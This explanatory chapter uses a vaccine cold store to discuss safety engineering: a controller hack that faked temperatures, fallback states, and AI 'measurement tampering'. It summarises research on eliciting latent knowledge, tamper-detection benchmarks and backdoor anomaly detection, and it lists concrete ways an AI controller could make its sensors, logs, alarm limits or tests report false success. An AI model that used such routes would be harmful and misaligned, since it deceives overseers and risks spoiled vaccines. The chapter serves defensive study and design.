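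They might have been able to falsify the temperatures too. *I spoke to the team who saw the French supermarket hack coming* (Poireault, 2026) describes a demonstration by Amir Zaltzman of the security company Claroty in August 2026. He showed that a compromised controller of one of the affected models could turn off the cooling while giving false temperature readings. According to Food & Drink Business, the stock could then spoil without an alarm or a record. The thermometers would still be correct, because the controller would falsify the readings later in the measuring chain.

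The manufacturer, Danfoss, had released fixes for these flaws in March and August 2025, but said that the controllers in the attack were obsolete or not up to date. A scan on 12 October found 2,752 controllers of one model open to the public internet, 1,590 of them in France. They were connected partly for safety. Poireault explains that European rules require shops to keep timestamped temperature records and have an alarm for abnormal warming, and that shops generally do this with connected equipment, which also allows remote maintenance. The agency advised disconnecting the controllers or restricting who could reach them.

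A cold store could limit the damage with a separate thermometer and alarm that have no network connection, and a fixed limit on how long a defrost may silence the alarm. Suppose the air reaches 15 °C during a defrost. A vial at 5 °C with a time constant of an hour passes 8 °C after

60 × ln(10/7) ≈ 21 minutes

so the alarm should never stay silent for more than about 20 minutes, whatever the controller's settings. At the end of an eight-hour defrost, the vial would be at almost 15 °C.

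### Responding to faults that nobody listed

A designer can prepare a specific response for each deviation on the list. If the readings stop, the controller can work from the last one for up to 135 minutes. If the camera's picture turns to grey mist, the controller can heat the lens and alert someone to check the door. An unforeseen deviation has no prepared response, but it may still cause a large residual or a failed challenge. For these cases, the system needs a general safe state that it can enter without knowing what is wrong.

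A fallback for the cold store is hard to find. Turning the cooler off lets the vaccine warm up, and running it constantly freezes the vaccine. A better choice is to ignore the thermometer and run the cooler on a timer, for the same share of each hour as in the past week. If the room was at 20 °C that week, the timer eventually holds the vaccine 15 °C below the room's current temperature. The vaccine then stays between 2 and 8 °C only while the room stays between 17 and 23 °C. On a hot weekend this isn't enough, so the plan also needs a person who can move the vaccine to another refrigerator. Boeing had an easier choice with MCAS, because the aircraft can fly safely with the software switched off.

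The software may also mistake an unforeseen fault for a listed one and respond wrongly, just as the temperatures in a sabotaged freezer can resemble those of an ordinary defrost. Each specific response should therefore have a limit in minutes or degrees. If the cold store is still warming after 20 minutes of "defrost", the software should stop treating it as a defrost, switch the cooler to the timer and call someone.

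## When an AI system makes its own sensors report success

Suppose the cold store's owner replaces the simple controller with an AI system that learns by trial and error. Each version of the system earns a point for every reading between 2 and 8 °C, and the training process keeps the version with the most points. A version that cools the vaccine misses a few points a day, because large deliveries and hot afternoons briefly warm the store. A version that keeps the probe in a stream of cool air misses none, even if the boxes by the door reach 12 °C.

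Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, call this *measurement tampering*, where an AI system manipulates several measurements to make it look as if it has achieved a good result when it hasn't. Unlike a fault, tampering is something training can select for. Suppose one candidate version in 10,000 falsifies the reading. A designer who picked a version at random would almost certainly avoid it, but a training process that tries 50,000 independent versions has a 99.3% chance of trying at least one that falsifies the reading, and it keeps that version if it scores highest. This probability does not depend on how often probes slip or wires corrode.

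An outside attacker also searches for weaknesses, but has to gain access first. The AI system already controls the cooler and the fan, and perhaps the log. In Jackson's argument, E contains statements about the environment that hold whatever the software does. A sensor assumption no longer meets that condition if training can produce software that makes it false.

*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, separates tampering from *specification gaming*, in which the system exploits a badly written goal. The obvious fix for specification gaming is a better-worded goal, and for tampering it is sturdier measurements. The distinction can depend on how the goal is worded. Cooling only the thermometer's probe is specification gaming if the owner's written goal is "the thermometer reads 5 °C", but tampering if the goal is "the vaccine is at 5 °C".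 The post also reserves the term "tampering" for cases where the measurements are robust enough that they couldn't all fail together by chance.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center, presents the standard thought experiment. Cameras watch a diamond in a vault. An AI model predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program uses these predictions to look for a sequence after which the diamond still appears to be there. Some of these sequences keep thieves out, but others let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the cameras. A person who sees only the predicted images can't tell whether a sequence protects the diamond or hides its theft.

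The predictor may contain the missing information. To predict the picture correctly after somebody puts up a photograph, it has to take the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues named the open problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

The obvious approach is to train a second model, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal state. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer correctly in all of those situations. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor's state represents. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ when the diamond is gone but a photograph makes it appear on camera. The training data contains no such cases because the photograph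 would also have fooled the people labelling them. Calibrating a sensor at a single temperature has the same weakness, since it can't distinguish a bias from a gain error.

The researchers test training strategies by playing a game. A builder proposes a strategy, and a breaker looks for any possible situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter. One convincing counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, so a rejected strategy might still work most of the time.

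### Adding sensors the system was not trained on

An engineer's first idea would be to add sensors that the AI system doesn't know about. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers this and several related ideas. The people who label the training examples would also have recordings from extra cameras or microphones, which the predictor never had to predict. They might then notice tampering that the original cameras missed.

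The counterexample is a human simulator that also predicts the extra readings, then works out what a person would conclude from all of them. This need not take much more computation. The AI system might notice the extra sensors, or guess where they are from what their owner did earlier. In the cold store, for example, it might learn about a second thermometer from an invoice.

Another proposal is to install sensors at random places and train a model to predict each reading from a description of the sensor. People could then use the model to predict readings for hundreds of sensors that were never installed. But every training example involves a real sensor. If the model can tell which sensors exist, a description of a missing one is evidence only that someone entered an unusual description, and the prediction could be anything. Also, if the AI system would have found the imaginary sensor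 and falsified its reading, the false reading is arguably the correct prediction.

People could also investigate afterwards, for instance by having another AI system explain how to build an X-ray machine that would show that the vault is empty. This fails if the first system has also tampered with the instruments that record the result. Needing working cameras for its own purposes might not stop it from tampering, since it could build other tools or hide useful information in the finest detail of a harmless-looking video.

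An experiment designed by an AI system can also create the evidence of tampering that it is supposed to find. To allow for this, an investigator might call a situation suspicious only if a short series of actions reveals something wrong. The Center gives a formula under which this rule fails. Suppose tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps can be undone and exposed in N steps. A simple 200-step attempt then takes only 10 steps to expose. A 2,600-step attempt takes 250, which is longer than tampering with an untouched vault from scratch, so the most thoroughly falsified vault would look the safest.

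The remaining proposal relies on the similarity between hidden and visible tampering. Someone who makes a camera show a false diamond has to specify the false picture, and a small change to that specification would make the camera show something absurd, such as a diamond floating in the air. People could reject a plan that closely resembles one that produces an absurd picture, even without knowing how the plan works.

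This fails if any small change to the plan stops it from working entirely. In the Center's extreme example, the AI system first installs a device that cuts the system's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Changing any one of those actions then produces no tampering, visible or hidden. More realistically, early actions may have to prepare for later ones in a chaotic environment, so similar outcomes need very different plans.

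The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* adds a counterexample to a different kind of proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator can earn this reward by using that state as a random number to choose among the situations that fit the pictures. Its answers then vary widely but give no information about the diamond.

Some of these counterexamples are far-fetched. The Center claims only that they are possible and did not estimate how likely they are. A hidden thermometer costs little and would expose a controller that has merely learned to cool one probe. But the counterexamples show that the hidden thermometer's usefulness depends on how much the AI system can find out about its surroundings.

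### Different reasons for the same picture

The Alignment Research Center's own approach looks at how the predictor arrives at its prediction. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from the fact that pictures of an undisturbed diamond are very regular. Several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it looks the same from one frame to the next. Normally the pictures are regular because light keeps reflecting from the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the pictures stay just as regular, but only because the robber designed the replica to match.

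The plan is to find the normal reason for the regularity on a set of trusted examples, then check whether it also accounts for a new prediction. Let f(x) measure how strongly the model predicts, for input x, that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted examples. For a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the factors that explain the variation in the trusted set. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. A strange new camera angle could therefore pass, and an ordinary-looking scene could fail. When it described the plan, the Center had no satisfactory definition of an "explanation" and no general way to find one.

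It is also uncertain that two mechanisms can always be told apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the difficulty with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a smaller number a and check whether

aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n.

Every prime passes. Nearly all other numbers fail for some choice of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

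Passing the test corresponds to a good sensor reading, a prime number to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Numbers picked at random that pass the test are almost always prime, but someone who searches for a number that passes and also has some property rare among primes may well find a Carmichael number.

A better test exists in this case. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. With n = 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1 but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 561 can't be prime. But the Fermat test doesn't automatically lead to the better one, and mathematicians didn't find such tests until the 1970s. A training process might similarly produce a good predictor without producing any way to tell its two kinds of success apart. Asking the predictor about tampering, or studying its internal workings, would then not help.

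The researcher knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that are impossible to distinguish efficiently, but put the chance at only about 20% that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

If it is false, designers could try to make tampering harder than the task itself by using many redundant sensors and teams that try to defeat them. The Center sees two dangers in relying on this. If a "reading" is whatever number ends up in a data centre, an AI system that takes over the data centre can falsify every reading at once. And if designers keep repairing the measurements without removing the reason to falsify them, the system may behave well for years, until it finds a method that gets past every repair.

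### The first measurements of detection

Roger and colleagues turned the thought experiment into four text datasets that anyone can use to test a detector. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and one correct label. In the *trusted* part, all measurements match the label. The *untrusted* part can include *fake positives*, examples where every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur. The detector has to distinguish fake positives from *real positives* without seeing the correct label for any untrusted example.

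| Dataset | Measurements | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault: short Python programs | The vault's highest shine, its highest hardness and its printed contents | The diamond object is still in the vault |
| Generated stories: an AI plans to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The account really holds enough money |
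| Text properties: a model rewrites a text according to a list of conditions | Whether the new text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The text met the last condition on the list |
| Function correctness: a program with five to ten tests | Whether each test passes | The program does what its description asks |

In one vault program, a robber removes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. Earlier lines of the program have replaced the functions that report the shine and the printed contents, so all three measurements are positive. The researchers wrote 29 templates for actions that never lead to tampering and 76 for harder ones, then combined them into 25,000 training examples, 5,000 of them trusted. In the untrusted part, 10% of examples were fake positives and 40% were real positives, so one in five apparent successes was false.

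They first trained a language model to predict the measurements, as the predictor in the thought experiment predicts camera pictures. Most of their detectors then used a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. The most successful one learns from examples of failed tampering. If the hardness reading is positive and the shine reading is negative, somebody has probably interfered. The probe learns to distinguish these mixed cases from trusted examples, in the hope that it will also recognise tampering that succeeded completely.

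Another probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. A third method first removes the direction in the model's internal numbers that shows whether all the measurements are positive. A probe trained on what remains can't simply repeat the measurements, so it may detect the diamond instead. A fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the whole model but leaves out the overall result for untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive.

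Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the vault programs, the probe for failed tampering scored 0.93, the strangeness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. They write in one passage that no technique came close to a probe trained on the correct labels, but in a summary table they write that four did.

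A score of 0.93 can still mean rejecting many real positives. The researchers fitted two bell curves to the scores and chose a threshold that let through only 3.8% of the fake positives. If both curves had the same width, that threshold would also reject about 38% of the real ones. This may be acceptable in training, where a rejected success only wastes effort, but it would make the method useless as an alarm in a working cold store.

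The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering again did best, while some simpler methods did worse than guessing because they had learned a feature that correlated with the wrong answer. On the text properties, the probe clearly beat the simple methods but did much worse than was possible with correct labels. On function correctness, nothing beat the simplest methods.

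The failure on program code matters because this dataset is closest to a problem engineers already have. A function meant to add two numbers but written to double the first passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A failure on a third test usually means an honest mistake. Mixed results are therefore no longer a sign of tampering, and the best probe has nothing useful to learn from. The model also had trouble predicting the test results.

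Even the good scores came from easier conditions than a designer would face. People or GPT-4 wrote all the examples of tampering, and no AI system was trying to avoid the detector. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "correct" labels, so a detector's score partly reflects how well it agrees with GPT-4. The vault programs come from templates, and the detectors performed about as well when the researchers replaced Python's keywords with random letters, so they seem to have relied more on patterns in the examples than on any knowledge of code.

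Simply asking the model works for the stories, since that is how the researchers got their labels. They doubt it would work where a model can extract more from the data than people can. A model trained on human writing may then answer with what a person would believe about the diamond, as the human simulator does.

### Whether there is enough to measure

Roger and colleagues think tampering may be easier to detect than other things a model represents, because incomplete tampering can make measurements contradict each other. For example, a clumsy attempt to falsify two cameras may succeed with only one, so their footage conflicts. A plan that simply fails to protect the diamond produces no such contradiction. Even a single video contains enough detail to contradict itself.

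This reasoning does not cover cases where someone else may tamper with the sensors. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI system protects them, there is evidence of attempted tampering even though the readings are true. A detector trained on such evidence could penalise the system for protecting the cameras.

A reviewer of the blog post objected more broadly that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. The reviewer considered the benchmark a useful testbed but found the boundary between tampering and specification gaming too unclear.

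Roger and colleagues answer part of this by claiming only that their method covers concrete outcomes that people can recognise and measure soon after the action, probably within a week. They argue that for many tasks this is enough to prevent most of the failures that build up through many small actions. In their example, an AI system running a power plant could appear to succeed by buying and reselling electricity or by falsifying the meters, but both would leave measurable traces elsewhere. They accept that the method would not help with research whose value nobody can judge until it is finished.

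It also helps to ask which harms a person would notice if nobody hid them. Measurements can't reveal a harm that appears decades later, and detecting tampering won't change that. The detector is useful for harms that would show up in the readings if the AI system didn't hide them. It suits a cold store, where staff can put a thermometer in any box. But the reviewer's objection seems right to me for a school that wants an AI tutor to make its pupils wiser, because the readings wouldn't normally show a failure even without tampering.

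### Later detectors

Researchers have since tested the idea of different mechanisms on models with a known defect. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer normally when a question mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The detector saw only easy questions with Alice. It recorded the outputs of probes at every layer of the model as a list of numbers x, and calculated their average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. It then scored a new example by the Mahalanobis distance

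√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is how many standard deviations it is from the average. For several numbers, it also accounts for how they normally vary together. If two numbers have a correlation of 0.9 and both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is about 1. If one is instead one standard deviation below average, the distance is about 4.5, although neither number is unusual by itself.

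*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested such detectors more widely. Some separated normal from anomalous behaviour very well, but results varied a lot between models. The paper concludes that simple methods may generally work as weak detectors. The tasks and triggers were simple, so the detectors' reliability in realistic settings remains uncertain.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe a more recent method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. It measures how well a set of trusted examples accounts for a model's output, and flags the output if they account for it poorly. It doesn't examine the model's internal numbers, which a model can learn to disguise. They tested the method on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave. The Alignment Research Center had recommended backdoors as a practice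 problem because the normal and planted behaviour clearly have different causes.

On image models, Keenan and colleagues' method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This rating can't be compared with the 0.93 in the vault experiment, which is a different measure. A planted trigger is also an easier target than tampering, because the same trigger tends to cause the same misbehaviour every time, whereas an AI system that falsifies a thermometer could do it in a new way each time.

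### Test files and physical sensors

In all of these experiments, people wrote the tampering, planted the trigger or trained the defect into the model, so the results can't show how often an AI agent would falsify its own measurements without prompting. None of the experiments involved a physical sensor.

Software tests are especially easy to tamper with. When an AI agent writes a program and tests grade it, the program and the tests are often files on the same computer. An agent with permission to edit the program may also be able to edit the tests, without needing to affect anything outside the computer. Roger and colleagues' first example of tampering is a model that forces its tests to pass.

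To falsify a thermometer's reading at the probe, an AI system needs a physical means of affecting it, such as a fan, a heater, a robot arm or a person who follows its instructions. But the measuring chain ends in software, so an agent that can write to the temperature log can produce the same false record by changing a number. According to the blog post, Christiano advised against the term "sensor tampering" because the word "sensor" makes people think too narrowly.

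Because of this difference, a designer who sees an agent edit a test file can conclude that it will take a shortcut when one is available, but not that it could work out how to cool a probe. An agent that leaves the thermometer alone may have had no way to reach it.

### A question to add to the lists

HAZOP guide words already cover the form of such a false reading, since cold air on the probe is a case of OTHER THAN, but they don't prompt the team to consider the controller as a cause. The team can therefore also ask, for each reading used to evaluate a system, whether that system can affect the reading.

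For a controller the answer is always yes, because the cooler is supposed to change the temperature. The team should look for ways the system can change the reading other than by changing the true quantity. The table lists some for an AI system that runs the cold store.

| Reading that counts as success | Path that bypasses the true quantity | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe stays between 2 and 8 °C | The fan directs cool air at the probe | Put the probe in a bottle of liquid among the boxes |
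| The log shows no warm periods | The system edits or deletes entries | Have the thermometer write to a separate recorder |
| The camera shows a closed door | The system switches off the light, and the software reports "closed" for a dark picture | Put the light on its own circuit and allow the answer "can't tell" |
| There are few alarms | The system raises the alarm limit | Set the limit in a device that the system can't reach |
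| Staff find no warm vials | The system chooses which vials they check | Have the staff choose at random |

Ordinary redundancy doesn't necessarily close these paths. Three thermometers made by different companies and calibrated in different laboratories still share the controller as a possible source of error if they all hang in an airstream it can affect or report to a log it can edit.

Whenever the AI system gets a new ability, the team has to ask again how it could make its sensors report success. A version that can only switch the cooler on and off has few ways to mislead its owner. If the owner later lets it order repairs, it could ask a technician to move the temperature probe to a colder spot, and the technician would have no reason to refuse.

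Keeping one measurement out of the score, such as a monthly check of random vials with a reference thermometer, also helps. Suppose this check catches 95% of the versions that tamper with the sensors, and the owner discards each one caught and trains another. If one new version in ten tampers, the version that finally passes has about a 0.6% chance of being a tamperer that the check missed. If nine in ten tamper, the chance is 31%. After a few failures in a row, the owner should therefore stop retraining and find the method of tampering that training keeps producing.
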